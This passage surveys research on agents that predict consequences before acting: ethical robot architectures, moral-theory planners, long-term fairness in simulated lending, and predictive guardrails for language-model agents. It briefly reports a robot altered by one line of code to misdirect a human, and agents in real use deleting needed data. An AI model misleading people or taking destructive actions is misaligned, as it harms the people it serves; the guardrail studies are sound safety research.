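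Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to two humanoid robots, one of which again played the human. About once a second, the other robot's "ethical layer" infers the human's destination from the direction of the human's gaze. It considers up to five destinations for its own robot: two marked locations and three points on the human's expected path. It discards any that the robot couldn't reach in time and predicts where both would end up under each of the others. The layer imposes the best option only if it outscores the next best by at least 0.2, so that noise in the scores doesn't cause needless switches.

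The robot behaved as intended in all four experiments. It kept away from a dangerous location when left to itself, and went there when ordered. When the human headed for danger, the robot blocked the human's path, even if that meant putting off an order. No experiment put two people in danger at once, so the results don't show whether the margin stops the robot from dithering.

As described, the margin could also lead the robot to rescue no one. If saving either of two people scores 0.9 and ignoring both scores 0.1, neither rescue beats the other by the required 0.2. The layer wouldn't intervene, and the robot would continue its errand. Comparing the best option with the robot's current action would work better. The robot would then start one rescue and abandon it only for a clearly better option.

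Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used a similar layer to show that predicting consequences does not make a robot act ethically. In their experiment, one of two buttons earns a reward, and only the robot knows which. The robot predicts which button the human is approaching and what would follow from each of five actions. When it scores outcomes by the human's reward, it waves and points whenever the human heads for the wrong button. By changing a single line of code, Vanderelst and Winfield made the robot hurry to the winning button itself or direct the human to the losing one. All three versions make the same forecasts, so the bad behaviour comes entirely from how the robot scores outcomes. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless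 cars.

### A proof that depends on an earlier move

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, tried to prove that a consequence engine behaves correctly by using a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of another program. They rebuilt the hole experiment on a 5 × 5 grid. The robot could move to any square in a straight line. At each step, each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole in the centre.

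The checker confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal. It couldn't confirm that nobody ever falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person who needed help. Dennis and colleagues did prove that a person never falls in if the robot detects that they are in danger and has a safe path to them.

The condition hides a failure of lookahead. The engine registers danger only when a person is next to the hole, and at the start nobody is. The robot therefore always moved first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. This put the hole between it and the second person. In a further analysis, the first person never fell in but the second sometimes did. Dennis and colleagues call this an artefact of their set-up, and say the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares.

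A planner that looked two moves ahead might have stayed within reach of both people. The proof does not require this, because it does not cover cases where the robot has already made a rescue impossible. Anyone who relies on a guarantee of this form needs to check whether the machine's own earlier choices can make its condition false.

### Judging a plan by its final state

Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid robot scores each option by the predicted final positions of the robot and the human, so it would count a person as safe if their path crossed a hazard and ended a metre beyond it. This caused no trouble in their experiments because the hazard was always a destination. Lindner and colleagues' planning framework has the same limitation.

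One advantage of judging only the final state is that a death counts once instead of again at every later step. But suppose a care robot can lift a patient into a chair in two ways. Both leave her comfortable, but one hurts her for three steps. If comfort at the end is worth 5 and each step of pain is worth −2, a final-state planner scores both lifts at 5, so it may choose the painful one. A planner that adds up every step scores the painful lift at −1 and the painless one at 5.

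*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets users ask why a robot chose one plan rather than another. Its planner keeps a partial record of how harm came about. Each bad fact has a marker that switches on when an action in the plan produces that fact. The do-no-harm principle rules out any plan that ends with a bad fact true and its marker on. But an action that undoes the harm also switches the marker off, so a plan that injures somebody and then treats the injury would pass.

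A designer who objects to such plans could add yes-or-no markers that no later action can clear, but each one can double the number of states. The markers also don't record how long someone was in pain or how severe the pain was.

### Moral limits on an ordinary goal

An MDP can count harm at every step and represent chance, which Lindner and colleagues' framework leaves out. In 2021, Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein introduced an MDP framework called the Ethically Compliant Autonomous System (ECAS). *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) describes ECAS as keeping an ordinary task reward and adding a separate moral principle. The planner seeks the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the principle.

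A principle that forbids risky policies can lead to a different choice than a penalty for injuries. Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a fast route, worth 10 points, with a 3% chance of injuring someone, or a slow route, worth 6 points, with a 0.5% chance. If an injury subtracts 100 points, the fast route has an expected score of 7 and the slow route 5.5, so the vehicle takes the fast route. If the principle instead forbids any policy with more than a 1% chance of injury, the vehicle takes the slow route, no matter how many points the fast route is worth.

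If the limit is 0.1%, neither route is permissible and the planner returns no plan. Kolker and colleagues consider this a weakness of ECAS. It seems tolerable for a parked vehicle, which can stay where it is, but not for one already moving at speed. The limit also applies only to predicted injuries, so the fast route will satisfy the principle if the planner's horizon ends before the dangerous part of that route.

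### Several moral theories in one planner

Kolker and colleagues built a planner that always returns the least objectionable policy it can find, even when every policy is open to objection. They start with a finite-horizon MDP and replace its single reward with several moral theories. Each theory defines what matters at each step and how to combine it with the probabilities. For example, a utilitarian theory adds up expected utility, while under an absolute ban on stealing, all that matters is whether a policy carries any chance of theft. The people who must approve the system rank the theories, and a higher-ranked theory overrides a lower one. Theories can share a rank if nobody is sure which should win.

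Kolker and colleagues use hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson, to compare policies when theories share a rank. The procedure evaluates a decision from the viewpoint of each future it might lead to, but judges it by what people knew when they made it. In their example, a company can either make a beauty product, which is certain to succeed, or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the company makes the beauty product, people can later object that it passed up the chance to save lives. They would have no such objection to the drug research, even if it failed, because it was the better choice on the evidence available at the time.

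The planner counts an outcome against a policy only if another policy was better in expectation beforehand and has a possible outcome that is better by the same theory. The condition about expectations keeps bad luck from counting as a moral error, much as Parfit's subjective rightness does. A policy's "non-acceptability" is the total probability of the outcomes that count against it, added up over the theories. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest total.

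### The lost insulin

Kolker and colleagues' main example comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery arrives in two hours. Each hour he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying. If he steals Carla's insulin, they both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

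If each death counts −10, the expected value of stealing is

$$0.15\times(-10)+0.15\times(-10)+0.1\times(-20)=-5$$

Waiting for one hour is worth −6. Hal has a 0.4 probability of surviving that hour, and if he does, he faces the same choice again. His best option then is to steal, which is worth −5, so waiting is worth at most −6 + 0.4 × (−5) = −8 over two hours. A planner therefore steals whether it counts only the first hour or both.

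The horizon therefore makes no difference in their example, but it does after a small change. This report adds the rows with a risk of 0.45, which differ from the original example only in that value.

| Hourly risk of death | Hours counted | Stealing now | Waiting first, then the best choice | Planner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | −5 | −6 | Steal |
| 0.6 | 2 | −5 | −8 | Steal |
| 0.45 | 1 | −5 | −4.5 | Wait |
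| 0.45 | 2 | −5 | −6.975 | Steal |

In the last row, if Hal survives the first hour, his best choice is to wait again because only one hour of risk remains. The value of waiting is therefore −4.5 + 0.55 × (−4.5) = −6.975. The one-hour planner waits and loses 1.975 compared with the two-hour planner, although both have the same values and probabilities. The two planners choose differently whenever the hourly risk is between about 0.29 and 0.5.

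The same horizon can make a planner too reluctant or too ready to steal, depending on when each harm occurs in the model. This model places every consequence of stealing in the first hour, including Carla's death. If her death came in the second hour instead, a one-hour planner would count only Hal's 0.25 chance of dying after the theft and score stealing at −2.5. It would then steal at an hourly risk of 0.28, even though waiting is slightly better over two hours (−4.8 against −5).

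Hypothetical retrospection can't correct this, because the planner looks back only from the end of its horizon. With a risk of 0.45 and a horizon of one hour, waiting is better in expectation, so the planner finds no objection to waiting even in the outcome where Hal dies. Hansson's procedure includes viewpoints up to the end of every major foreseeable development, but Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified it by using only the endpoints.

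With the original risk of 0.6, an equally ranked ban on stealing changes the verdict. Waiting for both hours now has a non-acceptability of 0.84, which is the chance that Hal dies when stealing was the better bet. Stealing has a non-acceptability of 1, since every outcome includes a theft that he could have avoided. The planner therefore waits. (Their formula, read literally, counts each objection separately and gives 3 for stealing, but the choice is the same.)

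That verdict would be the same if a death counted −10,000 instead of −10. Non-acceptability measures how likely an objection is, and the size of the loss affects only which policy has the better expected outcome under a theory. The planner is designed this way because moral theories share no common unit, so it doesn't need a figure for how many thefts are as bad as one death. But Jackson's drug case showed that a rule can go wrong by ignoring how bad the bad outcomes are. An 84% chance of an avoidable death seems much worse than a certain theft, and a person who thinks so would have to rank the utilitarian theory higher.

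### How the planner works and how large a problem it can handle

The algorithm's first stage explores the states reachable from the initial state, one time step at a time. For each state and time, it lists the expected results achievable from there, with one entry for each moral consideration. It discards a result if another is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one. Among the policies that remain, switching to one that does better on one consideration means doing worse on another. The second stage traces every possible history of each remaining policy, calculates each history's probability, and uses hypothetical retrospection to choose a policy.

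It can also pursue an ordinary goal within a budget. Kolker and colleagues included the budget because a business's planner might otherwise do good forever, for example by donating to charity until the business went bankrupt. With a budget and a policy that depends on the time step, the planner can donate for a while and still have enough left to reach its goal.

They tested the algorithm on a larger version of the insulin case, with 20 ten-minute steps. Hal has to walk to Carla's house, where he may be caught, search for the insulin, and decide whether to leave money for it. A planner that looked only one step ahead would find no benefit in setting out. In the runs below, the search explored 243 of the problem's 286 combinations of state and time. It ran on a laptop, and each runtime is an average over five runs.

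| Theories and their ranking | Policy chosen | Non-acceptability | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, equal | Steal | 0.109 | 44.5 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 | 44.7 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 | 44.0 |
| Both equal, with an equal ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 | 59.2 |
| Hal's welfare equal to a ban on stealing without payment, Carla's welfare lower | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 | 57.7 |

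Another version of the paper reports times of 52 to 77 milliseconds for the same tests. Both sets of times are short enough for a decision that allows ten minutes per step.

Kolker and colleagues say that non-acceptability partly recovers when Hal can compensate Carla, falling from 0.237 to 0.147. But in their table, that run also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's. In the runs without a rule about stealing, the same change in ranking reduced the figure from 0.109 to 0. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the payment made the theft more acceptable.

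The running times are a poor guide to larger problems, because Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially. If each step can turn out in two ways, a policy over 20 steps can have more than a million histories, and the planner compares the histories of every remaining policy. They recommend the algorithm only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny, and suggest two ways to make it faster. The planner could look only a fixed number of steps ahead, but that would bring back the one-hour planner's mistake. It could also sample histories instead of listing them all, but a sample can miss a rare accident, just as a small data set can.

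### What toy cases can show

This case is small enough for anyone to check the arithmetic, change one number and see why the decision changes. The insulin variation, like Kanwal and colleagues' moderator example, proves only that a longer horizon can reverse a choice, because the value 0.45 was chosen for this report to produce the reversal. The larger test shows that the program runs and responds to the rankings. Kolker and colleagues say that one of the program's verdicts matches intuition, but they had no independent test of whether the verdicts were right.

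All of these planners are also given their probabilities and don't have to estimate them. Suppose Hal's true hourly risk is 0.25. Over two hours, waiting is then better than stealing, at about −4.4 against −5. If a planner had to estimate the risk from 20 earlier patients, there is about a 38% chance that six or more of them would have died. The planner would then put the risk at 0.3 or higher and steal, even though its values and horizon were both right. None of the published tests includes this kind of error, although it is probably one of the most common in practice.

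The e-pucks were physical robots, and noise affected their results, but an external tracking system gave robot A everyone's position and a laptop ran its simulations. The designers told it where the hole was, and its pre-programmed world model couldn't respond to changes in the surroundings. The "people" drove forward and swerved by reflex. A remark quoted in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* seems about right: such a robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, which is a much weaker claim than that it can choose the right action all things considered.

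The designers also decide who is in the model. If they left Carla out of the insulin case and the hourly risk was 0.2, the planner would score stealing at −2.5, counting only Hal's chance of dying, and waiting at −3.6. It would steal, although the true value of stealing is −5. Neither looking further ahead nor hypothetical retrospection would help, because none of the predicted futures would include Carla.

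## Simulated lending: fairness rules judged one step ahead and over many steps

Lending simulations follow thousands of borrowers through repeated decisions, whereas Kolker and colleagues' insulin case involves two people and ends after two hours. The simulations are designed so that harm appears after the lending decision. A borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score, while one who defaults gets a lower score and has more trouble borrowing again. Most fairness rules for lenders compare approvals at the moment of decision, t = 0, but scores change at t = 1. A lender can therefore satisfy such a rule exactly and still leave the group the rule was meant to protect worse off.

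### The one-step model

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that sets a minimum credit score for each of two groups, a disadvantaged group A and a group B. It compares three policies: maximising profit alone, maximising profit subject to equal approval rates in both groups (demographic parity), and approving equal shares of the people in each group who would repay (equal opportunity).

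In their simulation, a repaid loan raises a score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of

$$75p-150(1-p)=225p-150$$

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If it earns 1, its expected profit is 5p − 4, so it wants p above 0.8. Borrowers between two thirds and 0.8 would gain from loans that the bank doesn't want to make.

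The bank's cut-off is higher than the borrowers', so maximising profit can't lower a group's average score, as Liu and colleagues proved. The fairness rules can lower it, because they may require the bank to lend below its own cut-off and don't prevent it from also lending below the borrowers' cut-off of two thirds.

Here is an invented group A with those payoffs:

| Share of group A | Repayment probability | Expected score change per loan | Bank's expected profit per loan |
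|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 20% | 0.7 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 60% | 0.4 | −60 | −2 |

The profit-maximising bank lends to the top 20%, which raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. Lending to 40% raises it by 12 points, the largest possible increase. Above 42.5%, the group does worse than under profit maximisation. At 60% the average doesn't change, which Liu and colleagues call stagnation, and at 70% it falls by 6 points.

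Under equal approval rates, the share of group A that gets loans depends on group B. Suppose 70% of B repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.4, so the bank would like to lend to 70% of B. If A makes up 10% of applicants, raising the common rate above 40% earns the bank 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on B for every 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 it loses on A, so it raises the rate to 70% and A's average score falls. If A makes up 40% of applicants, the bank would earn 0.3 for every 0.8 it lost, so it stops at 40%, the best rate for A. In this example, the rule harms A when A is less than a fifth of the applicants. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that if lending to A at B's usual rate would lower A's scores, equal approval rates harm A whenever A is a small enough minority.

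Equal opportunity is worse still in the example. With A at 10% of applicants, the bank approves 84% of the people in B who would repay. To match that rate in A, it has to lend to about 78% of the group, and A's average score falls by 10.6 points. In other populations equal approval is the worse rule, and Liu and colleagues concluded that neither is better in general. Equal opportunity can avoid harm that equal approval causes if the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that A's is shifted down. It can also make the bank lend less to A than it would for profit alone. This happens when scores within A are so unequal that the bank, seeking only profit, would already approve a larger share of the people who would repay in A than in B.

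Both rules are coarse as well as short-sighted. Equal approval counts a loan that ruins someone's credit the same as one that improves it, and equal opportunity leaves out loans to people who will default.

### The same rule with two different banks

Liu and colleagues also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the recorded repayment rates of Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity changed that average about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither fairness rule lowered the average.

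The borrowers were the same in both runs. The more cautious bank would require a repayment probability of about 91%, so it presumably settled on a lower common approval rate. A regulator who looked only at approvals would see that both banks complied but couldn't tell which one was doing harm.

They suggest choosing A's approval rate to raise A's scores as much as possible, with a cap on how much profit the bank gives up. In the invented example, that means lending to 40% of the group, if the cap allows the bank to lose its whole profit on A. This rule directly considers how loans change scores, but it needs a good forecast of those changes. They also found that the ordinary fairness rules are more likely to help when the bank underestimates how well A's members repay, because the bank then lends them too little and the rules push lending up.

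### A hundred steps

A one-step analysis leaves out what happens when the same people apply again with new scores. *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) simulated this over 100 steps, with the bank learning its thresholds from the results of its own loans. Under equal opportunity, the bank sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising bank would, and the gap in credit between the groups ended up wider. Srinivasan, a co-author, summarises the study in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020).

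In Liu and colleagues' credit data, equal opportunity had looked nearly harmless after one step. The contrast suggests that small differences add up, but the bank's learning also changed, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference. The disadvantaged group also received many more loans under equal opportunity. Srinivasan says one could call the rule better or worse for the group, depending on whether welfare is measured by loans or credit scores.

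A lender that obeys equal opportunity at every step can also break it over the whole period. As an invented example, suppose that in year 1 a lender approves 50% of the applicants in each group who would repay, and in year 2 it approves 90%. Group B has 100 such applicants in year 1 and 300 in year 2, while group A has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, the lender approves 320 of B's 400 (80%) but only 240 of A's 400 (60%), because most of A's applied in year 1, when the approval rate was lower.

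Long-term planning doesn't remove the problem by itself. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports, from another simulated bank, that adding the usual fairness constraints to a long-term objective doesn't necessarily produce long-term fairness.

### Eutopia

In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer simulation in which the lender's decisions also affect who applies. They simulated 12,000 men and 12,000 women using American income data. Repaying a loan makes the borrower wealthier, while a default or a refusal leaves wealth unchanged. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has had recent approvals. The lender trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 decision steps each, then ran for 3,000 more, and wealth was never reset. Palit and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times.

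The lender maximised profit plus a weighted fairness term. The weight rose while the lender was missing its fairness target and fell once the lender met it. The table gives the results for a lender whose training accounted for how applicants respond to it. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the ten runs.

| Fairness term | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's gain divided by women's |
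|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 ± 110 | 4.67 |
| Equal opportunity: shrink the gap in approval of good borrowers | 7.44 | 1,087 ± 332 | 3.98 |
| Equal opportunity: raise the lower group's rate | 6.71 | 208 ± 1,329 | 1.23 |
| Equal opportunity: raise the sum of the rates | 6.76 | 535 ± 1,187 | 1.78 |
| Wealth: shrink the gap | 4.91 | 47 ± 82 | 1.05 |
| Wealth: raise the poorer group's | 1.27 | 3,082 ± 27 | 0.10 |
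| Wealth: raise the sum | 4.72 | 1,956 ± 1,013 | 0.14 |

Shrinking the gap in approvals achieved almost nothing. The lender soon approved good borrowers of both sexes at nearly equal rates, the weight on fairness dropped to its minimum, and the lender pursued profit from then on. Men started wealthier and so applied more, eventually filing four times as many applications as women and receiving four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in a given episode peaked at about 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. A rule that covers only the treatment of applicants leaves out people who have stopped applying. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, which simulates borrowers who can opt out, likewise argues for judging fairness rules together with participation.

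Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness requires measuring outcomes instead of decisions. Their results support a narrower claim, because only one of their three wealth-based fairness terms worked. That term penalised the wealth gap, and under it nearly everyone got a loan at some point, at a cost of about a third of the maximum profit. The other two produced wider gaps than using no fairness term, this time with women far ahead.

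In the third row, men probably finished well ahead in some runs and women in others, so the gap of 208 reflects differences that cancelled in the average, not a near success. Palit and colleagues define the gap as an absolute value, but ten non-negative numbers that average 208 can't have a standard deviation above about 660. The reported standard deviation of 1,329 is possible only if some of the gaps were negative.

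They also trained a lender with a similar method that ignored how its decisions affected later applications. With five of the six fairness terms, this lender approved almost everybody, earned about 1.1 million, and left a wealth gap of more than 3,100. This is fairly good evidence that leaving the applicants' response out of training can make outcomes worse. It doesn't show that including the response makes a lender fair, since the lender trained with the response but no fairness term still left a gap of 1,181.

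### When a fairer rule also pays

A short horizon can also make a bank lend less than is in its own interest. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) used a version of Liu and colleagues' score changes to examine how a policy performs on the population it has already changed.

For the bank with a cut-off of 0.8, lending to an applicant exactly at the cut-off earns nothing on average today. If repaying would raise her repayment probability to 0.9, her next loan would then be worth 0.5 to the bank. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next time and loses nothing more. The first loan therefore has an expected future value of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which a bank that counts only the current round leaves out.

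Valdrighi and colleagues proved that under this condition, if fairness gets no weight or only a small weight, some larger weight would be at least as good for both the bank and fairness, and better for one of them. The proof covers rules that help the worse-off group without cutting anyone's approval rate. If a rule also cuts approvals in the better-off group, the result requires the bank to gain more on one group than it loses on the other. In tests on the American credit data, small fairness weights were inferior in this way when the bank counted only the results of loans it made.

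### What the simulated years depend on

None of these studies followed real borrowers after a loan. Liu and colleagues took the scores and repayment rates from records, but they assumed that a credit score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default. A longer simulation applies such assumptions again at every step.

Suppose an applicant repays with probability 0.6, so a first loan changes her score by −15 on average. A lender that looks one step ahead and cares about her score refuses. Another lender plans three loans, stopping if she defaults, and its model raises her repayment probability to 0.75 after one repaid loan and 0.85 after two. It expects

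$$-15+0.6\times18.75+0.45\times41.25\approx+14.8$$

and approves. But if the score only records how reliable she is, her probability stays at 0.6 and the same plan costs her 29.4 points on average. The lender with the longer horizon then does harm that the short-sighted one avoids. Unlike the compounding prediction errors of learned models, this mistake comes from one wrong assumption about cause and effect, and would remain even if every other part of the simulation were exact.

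The two 2026 studies differ on this assumption. Valdrighi and colleagues let the chance of repayment change with the score, while Palit and colleagues kept each person's chance of default fixed. In Eutopia, a default also has no consequences for the borrower, so no loan can hurt anyone. Palit and colleagues say they reproduce the delayed harm that Liu and colleagues found, but the causes are nearly opposite. The harm comes from too many bad loans to group A in Liu's model and from too few loans to women in Palit's.

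Lending records can't easily show which assumption is right, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reproduces this difficulty in a simulation with ten credit scores, where fairness-aware learners behaved like an ordinary learner and failed to correct unfairness in the whole population. *FairSense* (2025), a method for simulating long-term fairness, takes its loan model from earlier studies and compares its results with theirs. Using an existing model is better than inventing the numbers, but two simulations that share an assumption tend to agree even if it is false.

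Even a correct forecast can lead to bad decisions if it predicts the wrong thing. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a bank that judges itself by accuracy can score better when borrowers become less likely to repay. Suppose the penalty is 1 for wrongly refusing someone and 4 for a default, and an applicant repays with probability 0.8. Refusing her has an expected penalty of 0.8. If she gets a loan and defaults, and her repayment probability drops to 0.5, refusing her next time has an expected penalty of only 0.5, because the refusal is less likely to be a mistake.

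A rise in the average score can also hide harm to individuals. In the invented group A, lending to the 20% who repay with probability 0.7 raises the average by 1.5 points, but about six out of every 20 such borrowers default and lose 150 points each. A credit score is also only a stand-in for how someone's life is going, much as medical spending was a poor stand-in for illness in a health-care case discussed later. A borrower who defaults on a loan that paid for an urgent operation may be better off than if the bank had refused her, but each of these simulations would record her either as a loss or as no change.

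## Experiments with language-model agents that predict before acting

The lending simulations were only as good as the equations researchers wrote for them. An agent can use a language model to predict the results of an action without such equations, because the model's training text contains many accounts of what people did and what happened next. This is useful for software agents, which work on websites, file systems and office programs that are too complex to describe in a few formulas. Checking before acting also matters because agents in real use have deleted data that people needed.

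### How a language model predicts a result

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts an agent's next observation:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1}=f(c,\;o_1,\dots,o_t,\;a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Here c is the instructions, the o's are the agent's observations so far, and the a's are its actions. The last action, $a_t$, is only a proposal.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is setting up a programming project and proposes changing the computer's main version of Python to get the code running. The predictor receives the task, the current screen as text, the recent steps and the proposed command. A good prediction would be that the project will run but other software that relies on the old version will break, perhaps badly enough to require reinstalling the system. The agent can then drop the command and set up a separate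 copy of Python for the project instead. To look further ahead, the agent can feed the predicted screen back into the predictor as the next situation.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes language models that hold world knowledge implicitly from those that serve as separate simulators. When one model both chooses actions and predicts their outcomes, it may miss the same things in both tasks.

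Prediction accuracy depends heavily on training. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models predict the next state in five text environments and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real result exactly.

| Environment | Best model without examples | Best model with three examples | Small model (Qwen2.5-7B) trained on the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
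| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Exact matching counts a correct prediction as wrong if it is worded differently. So Li and colleagues also let agents choose their actions inside the trained model, then replayed those actions in the real environment. In the household tasks, this worked almost as well as acting in the real environment throughout (59% success against 62%). In the shopping tasks, success fell from 30% to 20%.

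A prediction can also match the real outcome almost word for word and still omit the detail the decision depends on. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) gives the example of a predicted shop page that reproduces most of the real page but leaves out the product the agent needs. This is a form of coarse-model error. Similarly, if a predictor described sending an email correctly but missed that one recipient was outside the company, its text would score well for similarity, and the agent would leak the contents. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns in general terms that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

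### Agents with an exact simulator

Better predictions may not be enough. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents a simulator that exactly copied the task environment. An agent could try an action in the copy and see its true result without changing the real environment. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, navigating to a target in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

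The experiments used nine models, all of which their makers have since replaced with newer ones. Each model was tested in three conditions: without the simulator, with the option to use it, and with instructions to simulate every action before taking it.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Success with forced simulation | Tasks in which it used the optional simulator |
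|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the optional simulator. When simulation was forced, all nine did worse, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Each model ran only once on what appear to be 684 tasks, so a change of four or five points could be chance, but the losses under forced simulation are too large to be chance.

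Qian and colleagues also report that some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases. This low use occurred mostly in a separate test with questions about pictures, where a video generator supplied the predictions. They put the share of misused predictions at about 15%. In the agent tasks, the common faults were repeating the same actions, planning repeatedly without making progress, and misreading simulation results. Agents that simulated more often also succeeded less often, though harder tasks probably prompt more simulation.

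The simulator was exact in the agent tasks, so these losses came from how the agents used it, not from bad predictions. Part of the loss may be due to the turn limit rather than to agents misreading the predictions. A task ended after 15 turns, and in the published procedure a simulated action uses up a turn just as a real one does. Under forced simulation, GPT-4o-mini used about 12 of its 14 turns per task on simulation, leaving about two for real actions. GPT-5 had about seven left and lost only 9 points. A test with a separate limit for simulated actions would show how much of the loss comes from the turn limit.

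The frozen lake task is the closest to an irreversible harm, because one wrong step ends the attempt. GPT-5 crossed 77% of the lakes without the simulator, 89% when it could choose to use it, and 91% when it had to. With only about 64 lakes, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a capable model may benefit from simulation where a mistake can't be undone.

### Advice and binding checks

Qian and colleagues measured task success. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, measured safety as well. A guardrail is a check on what an agent may do, and a predictive one judges an action by its expected consequences. They compared three arrangements:

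- no predictor
- an advisory predictor, which the agent may consult and may ignore
- a binding predictor, which checks each eligible action and sends it back for revision if the predicted risk is too high

The agents worked in two environments. HarnessAudit consists of digital office tasks with rules about which tools, records and channels an agent may use. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks with hazards, such as pouring water near a power strip. Four models acted as agents, and each normally served as its own predictor. In the table, the safety score measures how well an agent followed the rules, and both scores for the digital tasks run from 0 to 100.

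| Agent | Predictor | Digital: safety score | Digital: task completion | Household: task done | Household: task done, safety confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.81 | 83.63 | 77.64% | 22.98% |
| | Advisory | 73.40 | 84.42 | 77.64% | 24.22% |
| | Binding | 85.10 | 82.41 | 77.64% | 22.36% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.51 | 88.07 | 96.18% | 20.38% |
| | Advisory | 70.12 | 88.21 | 96.80% | 20.00% |
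| | Binding | 72.20 | 88.16 | 92.55% | 32.98% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.41 | 85.69 | 98.68% | 28.29% |
| | Advisory | 62.54 | 84.22 | 96.64% | 28.86% |
| | Binding | 74.50 | 77.26 | 94.23% | 21.15% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.51 | 89.81 | 97.50% | 27.50% |
| | Advisory | 75.12 | 83.31 | 95.00% | 22.00% |
| | Binding | 78.29 | 85.15 | 94.00% | 26.00% |

Advice did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen3.5-27B's safety score by 3.4 points, probably not by chance, since the score also fell by 5.9 and 4.8 points in repeats with two other predictors. Binding checks did better in the digital tasks than the paper's title suggests, raising the safety scores of all four agents by 2.7 to 10.1 points. However, they also lowered task completion for three of the agents, including GPT-5.6-Terra, which fell from 89.81 to 85.15.

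In the household tasks, only Gemini-3.7-Flash clearly became safer under the binding check. Small differences in these tasks mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of confirmed safe completion was 5.5 points lower with the advisory predictor available than with no predictor, even though the model never consulted it. The predictions can't have caused that difference, but the offer of an extra tool might have.

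Binding checks also make agents use more tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. This usually raises the cost of running an agent, since most providers charge by the token. Agents used an average of 134,710 tokens per digital task without a predictor and 850,448 with a binding one, or 6.3 times as many. In the household tasks, they used about 3.2 times as many with a binding predictor.

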